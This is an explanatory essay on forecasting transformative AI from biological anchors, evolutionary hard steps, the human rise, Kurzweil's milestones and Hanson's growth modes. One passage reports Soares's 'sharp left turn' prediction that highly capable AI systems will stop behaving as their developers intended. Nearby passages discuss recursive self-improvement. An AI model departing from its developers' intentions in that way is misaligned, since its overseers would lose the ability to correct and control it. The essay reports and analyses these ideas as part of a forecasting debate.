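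Yudkowsky's more fundamental objection, published in 2021, is that brains, evolution and AI developers use computation in such different ways that the amount one of them used is almost useless for predicting the amount another will need. He compares this to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People recognize that this prediction would be absurd because they know how differently food and electricity work. He thinks they would recognize the same problem with computation if they knew how either brains or future AI systems worked.

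Llama's training illustrates his point. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in twenty years. The 16,384 chips that Meta used draw up to 700 watts each, so together they can use that much in 18 minutes. This comparison is useless for measuring how much the model learned in that time.

Karnofsky argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that computation deserves more attention than energy because AI systems have improved steadily as they used more of it. They also began to match insects at some tasks when they used about as much computation as an insect's brain. Yudkowsky had dismissed an older estimate of evolution's total, 10⁴³ operations, as irrelevant. Karnofsky thought it reasonable to question that number as a central estimate, but not to call it irrelevant. He treated evolution's total as a soft upper bound, because people should be able to use computation at least as intelligently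 as blind selection did.

A reader replied that human research and evolution follow such different paths that anyone using one to predict the other must first show a connection between them. The reader conceded that a complete simulation of evolution would give a true upper bound, but thought it was too large to be useful for forecasting. Karnofsky pointed out that even the evolution anchor gave roughly a 50 percent chance of transformative AI this century in Cotra's model.

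If evolution had needed 10⁶⁰ FLOP, that larger total would matter only to a forecaster with no other evidence. Suppose such a forecaster thinks that the true requirement lies somewhere between today's budgets and evolution's total, and treats every power of ten in that range as equally likely. Each power of ten gets 5 percent if the range covers 20 of them and 2.5 percent if it covers 40, so evolution's total changes the forecast by a factor of two. Yudkowsky's early argument about takeoff was naive because it also spread belief evenly over powers of ten. A developer who has measured how loss falls with computation has much better evidence than evolution's total provides.

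Cotra also had doubts about her figure. AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ FLOP, less than animals collectively perform in a second by her estimate, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first animals with neurons. She also expected people to find easy ways to use less computation than evolution did. Food and space determine population size, so there were probably many more animals than evolution required. Accidental deaths also obscured differences in fitness, whereas a designer could test directly for the wanted ability.

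### Training runs that passed a human lifetime

Cotra's figure for a human lifetime is 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training used 2.5 times that much for Google's PaLM in 2022, about 21 times for GPT-4 in 2023, and about 350 times for Grok 3 in 2025.

PaLM could explain jokes and write short programs, but it could not do the work of an educated 32-year-old. So if the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, matching its lifetime computation was not enough to reproduce its abilities with the methods of 2022. This fits Cotra's expectation that networks would need far more computation.

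The comparison doesn't show that brains learn 350 times as efficiently as Grok 3. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which some estimates allow, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, more than it took to train GPT-4. The network and the person also learned different things. Llama was trained on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes, in many languages and subjects, and a fair comparison would have to account for that breadth. The 10²⁴ figure also leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain.

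Better algorithms also complicate the comparison, because Cotra stated her requirements for 2020 methods. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they are 3⁵, or 243, times as efficient after five years. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 then achieves as much as a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would have in 2020, which is twelve times the lifetime anchor's median. Yet by October 2026 no model had changed the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This is evidence against the lifetime anchor, but it isn't decisive, because Cotra gave the anchor a long tail of higher requirements.

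Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, examines why Cotra's forecast for the 2050s had come to look about twenty years too late. She had predicted fairly well how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. Her large error was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, when they improved by about 200 percent. She had based that assumption mainly on one study of image recognition, and wrote at the time that she had researched this part of the model least.

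The errors multiply. Alexander reports that her forecast, and a 2023 revision by Davidson, implied that effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year. Over six years, that is growth of about 2,200-fold at the forecast rate and 1.5 million-fold at the real one. When the forecaster John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the model's predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

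Alexander also found that the choice of anchors made surprisingly little difference. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and a model that keeps only a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same dates. He leaves open whether this was good design or luck. Measurements of AI progress improved the forecast without any new findings about worms or synapses.

Yudkowsky's criticism has a mixed record so far. He suspected that larger versions of the GPT design would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by 41 points since GPT-4 came out, and Alexander thinks no change of method in that time has been as fundamental as the one Yudkowsky expected. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra's median, because researchers would find a faster route if the current one proved slow. Alexander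 thinks he was basically right about the timing, although the current route turned out to be the fast one. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022, and Alexander supposes it is earlier now.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* describes an earlier report by the same writer, in which equally reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. The writer said so in the introduction and offered a flowchart of possible paths, with a response to each, instead of a single best guess.

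### Why four billion years may not measure difficulty

Everyone who asks how long intelligence took to evolve lives on a planet where it did evolve. This would be true whether intelligence appears on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion, so we can't infer how often it evolves from the fact that it evolved on Earth alone.

In 1983 the astrophysicist Brandon Carter used this selection effect to explain a coincidence. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the Sun will shine for about 10 billion years in all. These times are similar, although nothing obvious connects the pace of biology to a star's fuel supply. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars burn out, we would expect to be near the beginning of the Sun's life. If it usually takes far longer, most planets run out of time, and intelligence appears on the few others at some point before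 their stars burn out. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than stars last.

Observers on a planet where a difficult step succeeded can infer little about how difficult it was from how long it took. Suppose the step takes 100 billion years on average and a planet stays habitable for 5 billion. About 5 percent of planets succeed, and because success is roughly equally likely at any moment, they take about 2.5 billion years on average. If the step were a hundred times as hard, taking 10 trillion years on average, only about 0.05 percent of planets would succeed, but those planets would still take about 2.5 billion years on average.

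Carter's model has n such "hard steps", which have to happen in order. If a planet stays habitable for a time T, the share of all successes that have happened by time t is

(t/T)ⁿ.

On average, the successful planets then have T/(n + 1) left when the last step happens, and the steps are about that far apart. Carter first assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun shines, which leaves more than 5 billion years and suggests only one or two hard steps. By later estimates, the Earth will stay habitable for only about another billion years, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter. If the Earth has already been habitable for 4.4 billion years, T is 5.4 billion years, and setting T/(n + 1) to one billion years gives n = 4.4, so four or five steps. This is a rough inference from a single planet.

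The selection effect also matters for Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP, which covers only one successful attempt. If only one planet in a million with simple animals went on to produce human-level intelligence, someone rerunning evolution from that point would need about a million attempts, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Evolution's total is an upper bound on the computation needed to create intelligence only if a second attempt would probably succeed.

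Some writers have argued that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, clever engineers should be able to do so fairly soon. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined how much the selection effect weakens that argument. They found that the answer depends partly on how one should reason from one's own existence, which is disputed.

According to the self-indication assumption, a person should favour theories on which more observers exist, because her own existence is then less surprising. A universe in which intelligence evolves easily contains more observers, so this assumption largely removes the objection. According to the self-sampling assumption, she should instead reason as if she had been drawn at random from the observers who exist. All of them live where intelligence evolved, so their existence is little evidence of how rarely it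 evolves. Philosophers haven't settled which assumption is right, and each leads to conclusions that many of them find hard to accept.

Under the second assumption, Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence in animals such as octopuses and crows, because the selection effect guarantees only that our own ancestors became intelligent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a simple animal that lived well over 500 million years ago. Since then, octopuses have separately evolved large nervous systems, good eyes and the ability to solve problems. Crows make tools, although their line split from ours more than 300 million years ago. If complex learning had been a hard step, it would be very unlikely to have evolved several times on one planet. This evidence doesn't cover language or science, which these animals didn't develop. It also can't show that neurons or complex cells evolved easily,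 because octopuses and crows inherited both from ancestors they share with us.

If hard steps are typically about a billion years apart, there has been time for one or perhaps two in the 600 million years since the first neurons. Most of the improbability would then come from the earlier history of life, which Cotra's calculation leaves out and AI developers don't have to repeat.

In 2025, Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady and colleagues questioned whether there were any hard steps. Their *Science Advances* paper, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, starts from the usual candidates, such as the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, and animals. Biologists have often thought each of these improbable because it seems to have happened only once.

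Mills and colleagues suggest other reasons why only one case might be visible today. Earlier or parallel cases may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The first success may also have prevented later ones, just as bacteria would probably eat a new form of life that began in a pond today. They attribute the long delays to the state of the planet. Large active animals need a lot of oxygen, and the air has contained enough for them only in roughly the last tenth of the Earth's history. In this account, life took each step fairly soon after conditions allowed it, and humans arrived about when one would expect.

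If Mills and colleagues are right, intelligence took four billion years to evolve mostly because oceans, rocks and air changed slowly, which wouldn't delay a programmer. If Carter is right, the four billion years mostly reflect how long the planet stayed habitable. Under either account, we can't infer how hard intelligence is to create from how long it took to evolve, but the two differ greatly on how likely it would be to evolve on a second Earth.

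The 2025 paper offers an alternative explanation but does not prove that the steps were easy. It proposes ways to test the explanation, such as working out which conditions each step required and when the Earth first met them. Astronomers could also look for oxygen in the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If many of those planets had it, at least one of the supposedly hard steps would have to be common.

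## Which biological process resembles training, and whether the human rise predicts a jump in AI

Some writers forecast AI progress from only the last few million years of evolution. In that time, the brains of one lineage of apes grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and its descendants went on to farm, build cities and land on the Moon. These writers argue that if a modest biological change could lead to so much, a modest change in an AI might also lead to a sudden jump in its abilities. The comparison requires matching one part of AI development to evolution and another to a human life, and researchers disagree about which parts those are.

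### Training as evolution, as a lifetime, or as something in between

Buckman thinks training corresponds to evolution, and a human life to a single session with the finished model. He argues that this explains differences between networks and people that would be puzzling if training were like schooling. A network is trained on far more text than any child hears, but evolution also drew on far more experience than one child has. Training a network in one skill can ruin another, and species can also lose old abilities as they evolve. Within a session, a model's parameters no longer change, but it can still learn a new task from an explanation or a handful of examples, much as a person does.

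If Buckman is right, the months of training are the slow part of AI development and sessions are the fast part. He points out a weakness in his comparison. Large models have more parameters than human DNA could store, and a model starts a session far more capable than a newborn. Training therefore seems to provide much that evolution does not, and that each child has to learn.

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares training to learning over a lifetime, program code to the genome, and engineers to evolution. The essay argues that engineers will keep this role because automated search is a poor way to design learning algorithms. Search works well for programs that run quickly and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A computer can test such a program thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm has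 simple principles but may take weeks to run, so a search could try very few candidates.

On this view, AI development has no stage like the four billion years of evolution. Its speed depends on how quickly engineers find better learning algorithms and how long each training run takes. Since the essay appeared in 2021, AlphaEvolve has automated part of this search, but for pieces of a program that take little compute to test, which fits the essay's rule.

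Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, took a position between these two in October 2025. He told Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that pre-training is a "crappy evolution". A zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution built in the ability, and pre-training gives a model a comparable head start by making it imitate documents from the internet. Patel objected that evolution passes on a way of acquiring knowledge, while pre-training passes on the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pre-training both stores facts and builds the internal machinery that lets a model learn within a session. He suspects the facts get in the way, and would like to remove most of them and keep the machinery.

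A month later, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an interview that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (Patel 2025, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). If he is right, neither match is close, because pre-training covers more text than thousands of people could read in their lives, yet produces a poorer learner than evolution did.

Genewein and colleagues compare successive AI systems instead of the parts of one system. They match three forms of recursive self-improvement to three ways in which humans became more capable:

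- Genetic improvement changes the code and hardware designs of the next AI, as evolution changes genomes.
- Memetic improvement passes on data that saves later effort, such as proofs, software tools and notes, as human culture does.
- Cooperative improvement comes from dividing up work. Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had also had to hunt and farm for his food.

Human genes change slowly, so culture and cooperation produced most of the recent gains in what people can do. An AI's code can change within minutes, so Genewein and colleagues think improvements to the code could matter much more for AI than genetic improvement has for humans. They are less sure about cooperation, because today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel and only a little from specialising.

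### What one cycle leaves for the next

All these comparisons can be checked by asking what carries over from one cycle to the next.

| Process | One cycle | What carries over | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution without culture | A generation | Genomes | Everything the individuals learned |
| Human life with culture | A generation | Genomes, and whatever people taught, wrote or built | Most of what each person knew |
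| Training | A parameter update | All the parameters, slightly changed | Whatever later updates overwrite |
| Use of a finished model | A session | Nothing, unless someone saves the text | What the model worked out |
| Development of a new model from scratch | Several months or more | Code, data and research findings | The old model's parameters |

By this test, training resembles a lifetime more than it resembles evolution. Each update builds on all the earlier ones, just as a person wakes up with yesterday's memories. Buckman's matching fits sessions better. A model that solves a difficult problem in one session starts the next with the same parameters as before, much as an animal's young are born without what their parent learned.

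Genewein's memetic improvement would change this by saving and reusing the results of sessions. Developers already do this when they train a new model on the best outputs of an old one, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games.

### The argument from the human rise

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives a detailed version of the argument that the human rise predicts a jump in AI. It depends on five claims:

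1. The biological change from ape to human was small and took little evolutionary time.
2. It brought a huge gain in capability.
3. Improvements did not become much harder to find along the way.
4. Engineers can find such improvements at least as easily as natural selection did.
5. An AI can use each improvement to find the next, which evolution could not do.

These claims lead Yudkowsky to the same conclusion as in 2008, that a self-improving AI will either get stuck early or race ahead.

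The case for a small biological change rests partly on anatomy, since a human brain looks much like an enlarged chimpanzee brain. It also rests on how slowly genes spread. A variant that raises the number of offspring by a fraction s takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. With an advantage of 3 percent and a population of 500,000, that is

2 × ln(500,000)/0.03 ≈ 875 generations.

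Humans and chimpanzees separated about 6.5 million years ago, or 260,000 generations at 25 years each. Only about 300 such variants could have spread one after another in that time. Many more could have spread at the same time, but a variant that is useful only in combination with another cannot spread until the other is common. So there was little time to evolve a complicated new organ.

Yudkowsky argues from the brain's energy use that improvements did not become much harder to find. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If more thinking would bring little benefit, selection should favour saving the energy, and brains should shrink. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used. Similarly, people who get cheaper light bulbs may spend more on lighting, because it has become worthwhile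 to light more rooms.

Selection for intelligence may also have become much stronger over time, which could have hidden that intelligence was getting harder to improve. Yudkowsky replies that a new variant with reproductive advantage s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the population, so if improvements had become tiny, nearly all of them would have vanished and evolution would have stalled. He allows an exception if everyone preferred the cleverest available mate, because a very small gain in intelligence could then have produced a large gain in offspring.

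This is reasonable evidence that larger brains remained an advantage for most of the last few million years, but weaker evidence about what happens beyond the human level. Yudkowsky notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today, and that the benefit of further growth may have levelled off recently.

Yudkowsky uses the wheel to compare engineers with natural selection. Freely turning wheels are efficient, but they have hardly ever evolved because a partly built wheel is useless. An engineer can plan the whole wheel before making any of it. He therefore expects that if natural selection found an improvement easily, people will not find it very hard. Evolution took far less time to get from *Homo erectus*, an early human species, to modern humans than it took to reach *Homo erectus*. He would therefore be astonished if engineers needed eighty years to build an AI at the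 level of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach the level of modern humans.

AI has not followed that route. Language models could write fluent essays while they still made mistakes in simple counting, and they never went through a stage where they had the abilities of *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky anticipated something like this when he wrote that, if the second stage turned out to be slow, engineers would probably have matched *Homo erectus* on many tasks without building anything like its brain. In that case, the intervals between fossils are a poor guide to the intervals between AI systems.

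The human record provides no evidence for the claim about feedback, because no human ancestor could redesign its own brain. Nobody has observed what happens when a learner can. This part of the forecast depends on evidence about AI research, where the feedback measured in 2026 was still below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

Soares (2022) makes the same comparison with chimpanzees in *A central AI alignment problem*, where he predicts a "sharp left turn". He expects that AI systems will at some point start to work very well far outside their training conditions, and will be able to reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He also predicts, as a separate claim, that they will then stop behaving as their developers intended. "Sharp" suggests an abrupt change, but his summary gives no duration, and he says he is stating the prediction without arguing for it there.

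### How much of the gain came from better brains

The claim of a huge gain in capability can refer to one person or to a civilisation. About 400,000 people worked on the first Moon landing, using knowledge that others had gathered over centuries. Most of the visible gain came long after the biological change that is supposed to explain it. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years but has farmed for only the last 12,000 or so, about 4 percent of that time.

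Yudkowsky considers at length the objection that the great advantage of humans may be that they can talk, and so build up knowledge across many brains. If that was a threshold, the objection goes, humans have already crossed it, and an AI would gain nothing by crossing it again.

He answers that humans may be only 1 percent of the way past the threshold, because people can't copy a skill directly from one head to another, while an AI might run a thousand copies of an Einstein that share their thoughts. But he also acknowledges that the gains could shrink, since going from no shared knowledge to a little may matter far more than going from a little to nearly all of it.

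He doubts that chimpanzees would ever understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills perfectly. Brains and culture probably both had to be good enough, as a car needs both an engine and wheels. If so, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them, which is a problem for the forecast because its strength depends on how much of the gain came from the brain alone.

### Pope's reply

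In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that culture explains why the human rise was so sudden and why we should not expect AI to repeat it.

In most species, he writes, animals learn throughout their lives and pass on almost none of it when they die. Only the genomes change between generations, and only slightly. A brain makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in the generation it takes evolution to make one. Animals had therefore been learning an enormous amount for hundreds of millions of years, and almost all of it was lost.

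Culture preserved some of it. Pope assumes that one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns passes to the next, and that a brain update gathers at least as much information as a generation of selection. Culture then accumulates information faster than evolution by a factor of at least

1.2 × 10⁹/10⁴ = 120,000.

Individual brains could have improved smoothly for millions of years with little visible effect, until what they learned began to accumulate across generations. The human rise therefore does not require a sudden improvement in individual brains.

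Estimates in bits give a rough check. By Landauer's method, a person remembers about 740 million bits by the age of twenty, and a ten-thousandth of that is 74,000 bits. If selection adds at most 1 bit per generation, culture is 74,000 times as fast, close to Pope's figure. But Hledík and colleagues calculated that selection could in principle add 600 bits per generation, which would lower the factor to about 120. Different people also know different things, which would raise the factor again. Culture is much faster in each case, but how much faster is very uncertain.

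Pope argues that AI development has no comparable amount of lost learning to recover. To lose learning the way evolution did, a developer would have to train vast numbers of small models for a billion steps each, then delete them all after making one small change to the program. Developers instead put most of a training budget into one large model and use small ones to plan it. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

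Experiments with nested learning have also shown little benefit from giving the inner process far more computation than the outer one. Pope cites a method that gave the inner process 10 to 40 times more. Later researchers removed nearly all of the inner computation and got about the same performance.

Developers do discard a model's parameters when they train its successor from scratch. But each new model uses much more computation than the last, so this wastes little. If every model uses four times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used

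1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

as much as the newest. Even a perfect way of reusing them would add only a third to its training.

Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. AI could speed up AI research, or it could gather its own training data through rapid experiments, for example in biology. He expects either to produce a smaller jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly introduce a process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He argues that forecasters should judge these possibilities by evidence about AI, since the cause of the human jump is absent in AI.

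### Objections to Pope's account

Pope seems to have underestimated the computation OpenAI used to tune GPT-4's design and training, which he doubted was as much as the final run used. By Epoch AI's estimate, final runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024, so everything else used about nine times as much, which is still far below a factor of a billion. The estimate covers all of the company's research, not just the tuning of one model, and the researchers kept what they learned.

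The history of culture is a more serious difficulty. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching adults, so some of what an animal learns can outlast its life. Early humans made stone tools for more than two million years, and one kind of hand axe changed little for about a million years. Passing on some knowledge was evidently not enough for rapid progress.

A small biological change could still have mattered if it moved culture past the threshold where people invent techniques faster than they forget them. Suppose a group forgets 10 percent of its techniques in each generation and invents new ones equal to 9 percent, so its stock slowly shrinks. If slightly better memory or teaching cuts the loss to 8 percent, the stock grows by 1 percent a generation and doubles in about 1,700 years. On this account, accumulation caused the jump, as Pope argues, but a minor improvement in brains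 could have set it off, as Yudkowsky argues.

The explanation also fits *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, which describes early culture as a chicken-and-egg problem. Nobody gained by sharing ideas if no one was listening, and vice versa. An AI doesn't face this problem because it starts with a library of human ideas.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a January 2025 review, keeps an improved version of the evolution analogy and argues that it gives reasons for both reassurance and concern. The debate has therefore moved from whether evolution is relevant to which features of AI could play the role that culture played in the human rise.

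### Whether AI has a reserve of its own

The obvious candidate for a similar change in AI is letting models keep what they work out in sessions, which they now lose. Karpathy complained in 2025 that you can't tell a model something and have it remember. Researchers call the ability to do this continual learning, and Genewein and colleagues still list it among the things AI needs to reach the human level. If millions of copies of a model could keep and share what they learned, the change might resemble the beginning of human culture.

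A reader of Pope's essay asked whether long chains of reasoning already resemble evolution, in which a brain updates many times per generation, since a model may write a lot of text before its parameters change once. An attempt may run to 10,000 tokens, or perhaps a million for a long software task, which is still far fewer than the 1.2 billion brain updates per generation in Pope's example. Another reader pointed out that training can also adjust a model according to what it wrote during the attempt, while natural selection can't adjust genes according to what an animal saw or thought.

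A comparison by Patel seems to suggest an enormous reserve. He divided the storage in the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 by its 15 trillion training tokens and got 0.07 bits per token. During a session, the same model keeps about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token it reads, 35 million times as much.

However, the model calculates most of that memory from its parameters and the earlier text, and can do so again if someone saves the text. Identifying one token in Llama's vocabulary takes about 17 bits, but the model stores 320 kilobytes, or more than 2.5 million bits, for each token. Deleting the working memory therefore loses far less information than Patel's ratio suggests.

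The amount of text in sessions gives a better idea of the possible reserve. Suppose a billion people each exchange 5,000 tokens a day with a model. That makes 1.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens a year, about 120 times as many as Llama's training used. Much of this text would be repetitive or wrong, so 120 is generous. The effective computation used for AI has been growing about elevenfold a year, and at that pace a hundredfold increase takes about two years. Two years of progress within a few weeks would be a real jump, though far smaller than Pope's factor of a billion.

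Copies of an AI model could quickly share what they learn. If a million copies each wrote a 1,000-token note about the day's work, the notes would total a billion tokens. Llama's training processed that much text in about eight minutes. A lesson could therefore spread to every copy within a day, while a person needs years to pass on a profession.

Finding out which notes were right would take much longer. Genewein and colleagues report some evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving or get worse. AlphaZero avoided this because the rules of chess determine who has won. Outside games, mathematics and some programming, there is often no check that is both fast and reliable, and Genewein and colleagues think recursive improvement could stall for this reason.

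Partial forms of shared learning were already in use by 2026. Models search the web, look up saved notes and use software that other models wrote. Genewein and colleagues think that some self-improvement through data may already be under way, but it had not produced a visible jump in Epoch's index by September 2026.

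## Whether a series of ever faster stages predicts the next one

Evolution took four billion years, a person's education takes twenty years, and training a neural network takes three months. Education is 200 million times shorter than evolution, and training is about 80 times shorter than education. These ratios differ too much to support a prediction that the next stage, an AI improving itself, will take hours. Dividing three months by the larger ratio gives 0.04 seconds, and dividing by the smaller gives just over a day.

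In two well-known arguments, Kurzweil and the economist Robin Hanson looked for a more regular pattern. Kurzweil used a long list of events, from the early universe to the computer. Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, measured the growth of the world economy.

### Kurzweil's milestones

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted how long ago each milestone happened against how long the next one took to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, with billions of years between the earliest milestones and only decades between the latest. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he writes that technological evolution "emerges smoothly" from biological evolution. He expects a "singularity" around 2045, when AI and other technologies will have transformed the world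 so deeply that it is hard to predict what comes after.

Kurzweil also claims that the progress of the whole twentieth century would take 20 years at the pace of the year 2000, and that the world would make as much progress again in 14 years, then in seven. Michael Bess continues this halving in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* and reaches a fifteenth period of about seven hours, which he considers absurd.

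The straight line on Kurzweil's chart could appear even if nothing had accelerated. Suppose exactly one memorable thing has happened in a village every year for a million years, and a villager wants a short list that covers the whole period and includes something recent. She picks events from 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so history appears to speed up on her list, although the pace of events never changed.

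*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) gives the general rule. If every event on a list happened r times as long ago as the next one, an event t years ago is followed by a gap of

t − t/r = (1 − 1/r) × t.

The gap between one event and the next is always the same fraction of how long ago the event happened, so plotting the gap against that time on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. Someone who made a similar list of events in 1600 would get the same line, with the fastest change just before 1600.

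Kurzweil's points come from lists that the physicist Theodore Modis collected. Modis grouped the lists' 302 events into 28 main milestones, five of which appear below. Some of his dates look odd because each is the average of the dates of several events.

| Milestone | Years ago | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of the time before the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 1.9 billion | 48% |
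| Humans and chimpanzees separate | 5.1 million | 2.9 million | 57% |
| Agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 | 43% |
| Printing and the scientific method | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Industrial Revolution | 223 | 123 | 55% |

The gaps shrink from almost two billion years to little more than a century, but each is about half the time left before the present. The villager's method would produce this pattern. Real acceleration could produce it too, so the pattern doesn't prove that the pace of history was constant.

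Kurzweil presented the lists as 15 independent sources. Modis (2006) objects in *The Singularity Myth* that they all came from two articles of his own and were not all independent. One list consisted of his own guesses, another was an average of thirteen others, and a third came from a biology teacher's homework assignment on the internet. Even independent lists could share a bias, because everyone who writes one knows recent events best. Modis (2012) concedes in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that this bias alone could explain the pattern he had found.

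In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Kevin Drum extended the line on Kurzweil's chart and concluded that the singularity should be "right on our doorstep", not forty years away. Kurzweil replied that such a line can't validly be extended. He is right, because a logarithmic axis of years before the present runs from ten years ago to one year ago to five weeks ago and never reaches the future. He says the chart shows only that major changes have come faster and faster. For forecasts he uses other charts with an ordinary calendar axis, such as one of computing power per dollar.

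This is a good defence of his forecasting method, but it means the milestones don't support the forecast. They are also weak evidence of past acceleration, since the choice of events could have produced the pattern. A better test would use a measure that doesn't depend on which events seem important. *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution* estimates how fast the bodies of early animals changed. The rate peaked near the start of the Cambrian period, about 540 million years ago, then fell steeply, so at least this part of evolution did not steadily speed up.

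Modis also tried to forecast the next milestones. An exponential curve put them in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with a new one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within a year after that. An S-shaped curve, which starts like an exponential but later levels off, fitted slightly better and put the next two in 2033 and 2078. The exponential forecast has failed. His expectation that rapid growth would soon level off has also held up poorly. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold before reaching its limit. The latest Intel processor he considered had 3.1 billion, while each of the H100 chips that trained Llama has 80 billion, about 26 times as many.

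### Hanson's growth modes

World product, the value of everything people produce in a year, is a more consistent measure than a list of milestones. Economists have no direct figures for most of history, but until recently most people lived close to subsistence, so population is a rough substitute. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) in his preferred model describes 54 estimates of world product over the last two million years as three "growth modes", each with its own constant doubling time. For comparison, he added an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains.

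| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 150 times as fast |
| Farming | 909 years | 250 times as fast |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 140 times as fast |

If a new mode grew faster than industry by one of these three factors, the economy would double every 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67 million-fold in a year. Hanson mentions computers that replace most human labour as a possible cause. In his December 2000 version, he writes that the record "weakly suggests" that a mode with a doubling time of days could appear within a century (Hanson's abstract).

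Hanson tested the approach by fitting his models only to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with growth in the twentieth century. World product grew 37-fold. A simpler model, the sum of four exponentials, forecast 35-fold growth, while his preferred model forecast 22-fold. Leaving out the later data hardly changed the preferred model's doubling time for industry, but it moved the date at which industry became dominant from 2020 to 2060. He concluded that the estimated growth rates are more reliable than the dates. However, industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so the models' ability to extrapolate it doesn't show that they can predict a new transition.

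A harder test is to imagine a forecaster in the farming era who knows only the two earlier ratios, 150 and 250. She would expect the next doubling time to be between 3.7 and 6 years. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, the fastest doubling of world output took 15 years and ended in 1975, and later doublings have taken 20 years or more. She would have been right to expect a huge acceleration, but even the fastest doubling took at least two and a half times as long as she predicted.

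The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years therefore comes from the fitted curve, and the world economy has never grown that fast. Hanson explained the difference by saying that the world was partway through a long transition to the full industrial rate. But growth would have to speed up to reach that rate, and the doublings since 1975 have become slower. In a later restatement, *The Growth Groove Game* on Overcoming Bias, he gives the industrial doubling time as about fifteen years.

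### Predicting a fourth transition from two or three

If the speed-up at each transition is a random draw from one bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a standard statistical formula gives the range that should contain the next speed-up 95 percent of the time.

| Evidence used | Range for the next doubling time |
|---|---|
| Hunting to farming, farming to industry | 50 minutes to 12 years |
| The same, plus animal brains to hunting | 3 days to 8 weeks |
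| All three, with industry doubling every 15 years instead of 6.3 | 1 day to 4 years |

A range based on only the two economic transitions includes both an economy that doubles within an hour and one that grows more slowly than the industrial mode. The narrower range depends on adding the growth of animal brains, which Hanson says isn't directly comparable with economic growth. All three calculations also assume that another transition will happen and will resemble the earlier ones, which is what the argument is supposed to show.

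The forecast also depends on what counts as a mode. Hanson's four-exponential model includes a mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. This mode has no obvious historical meaning and mainly helps the curve bend gradually. With it, growth speeds up by factors of only 15 and 4 in the last two steps, and the forecasts for the next doubling time range from 18 days to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) had given a similar range, from one month to four years.

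History may also have accelerated smoothly instead of in separate modes. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an ever-steeper curve to world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, but population growth has been slowing for decades. When Hanson fitted a curve of this kind to world product, it reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for his preferred model of separate modes. However, a good fit is easy to get with flexible curves and rough data. A participant in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity* points out that any curve fits if the forecaster attributes every deviation to unexplained error. He adds that the data are so bad that mathematics may offer little more insight than verbal argument.

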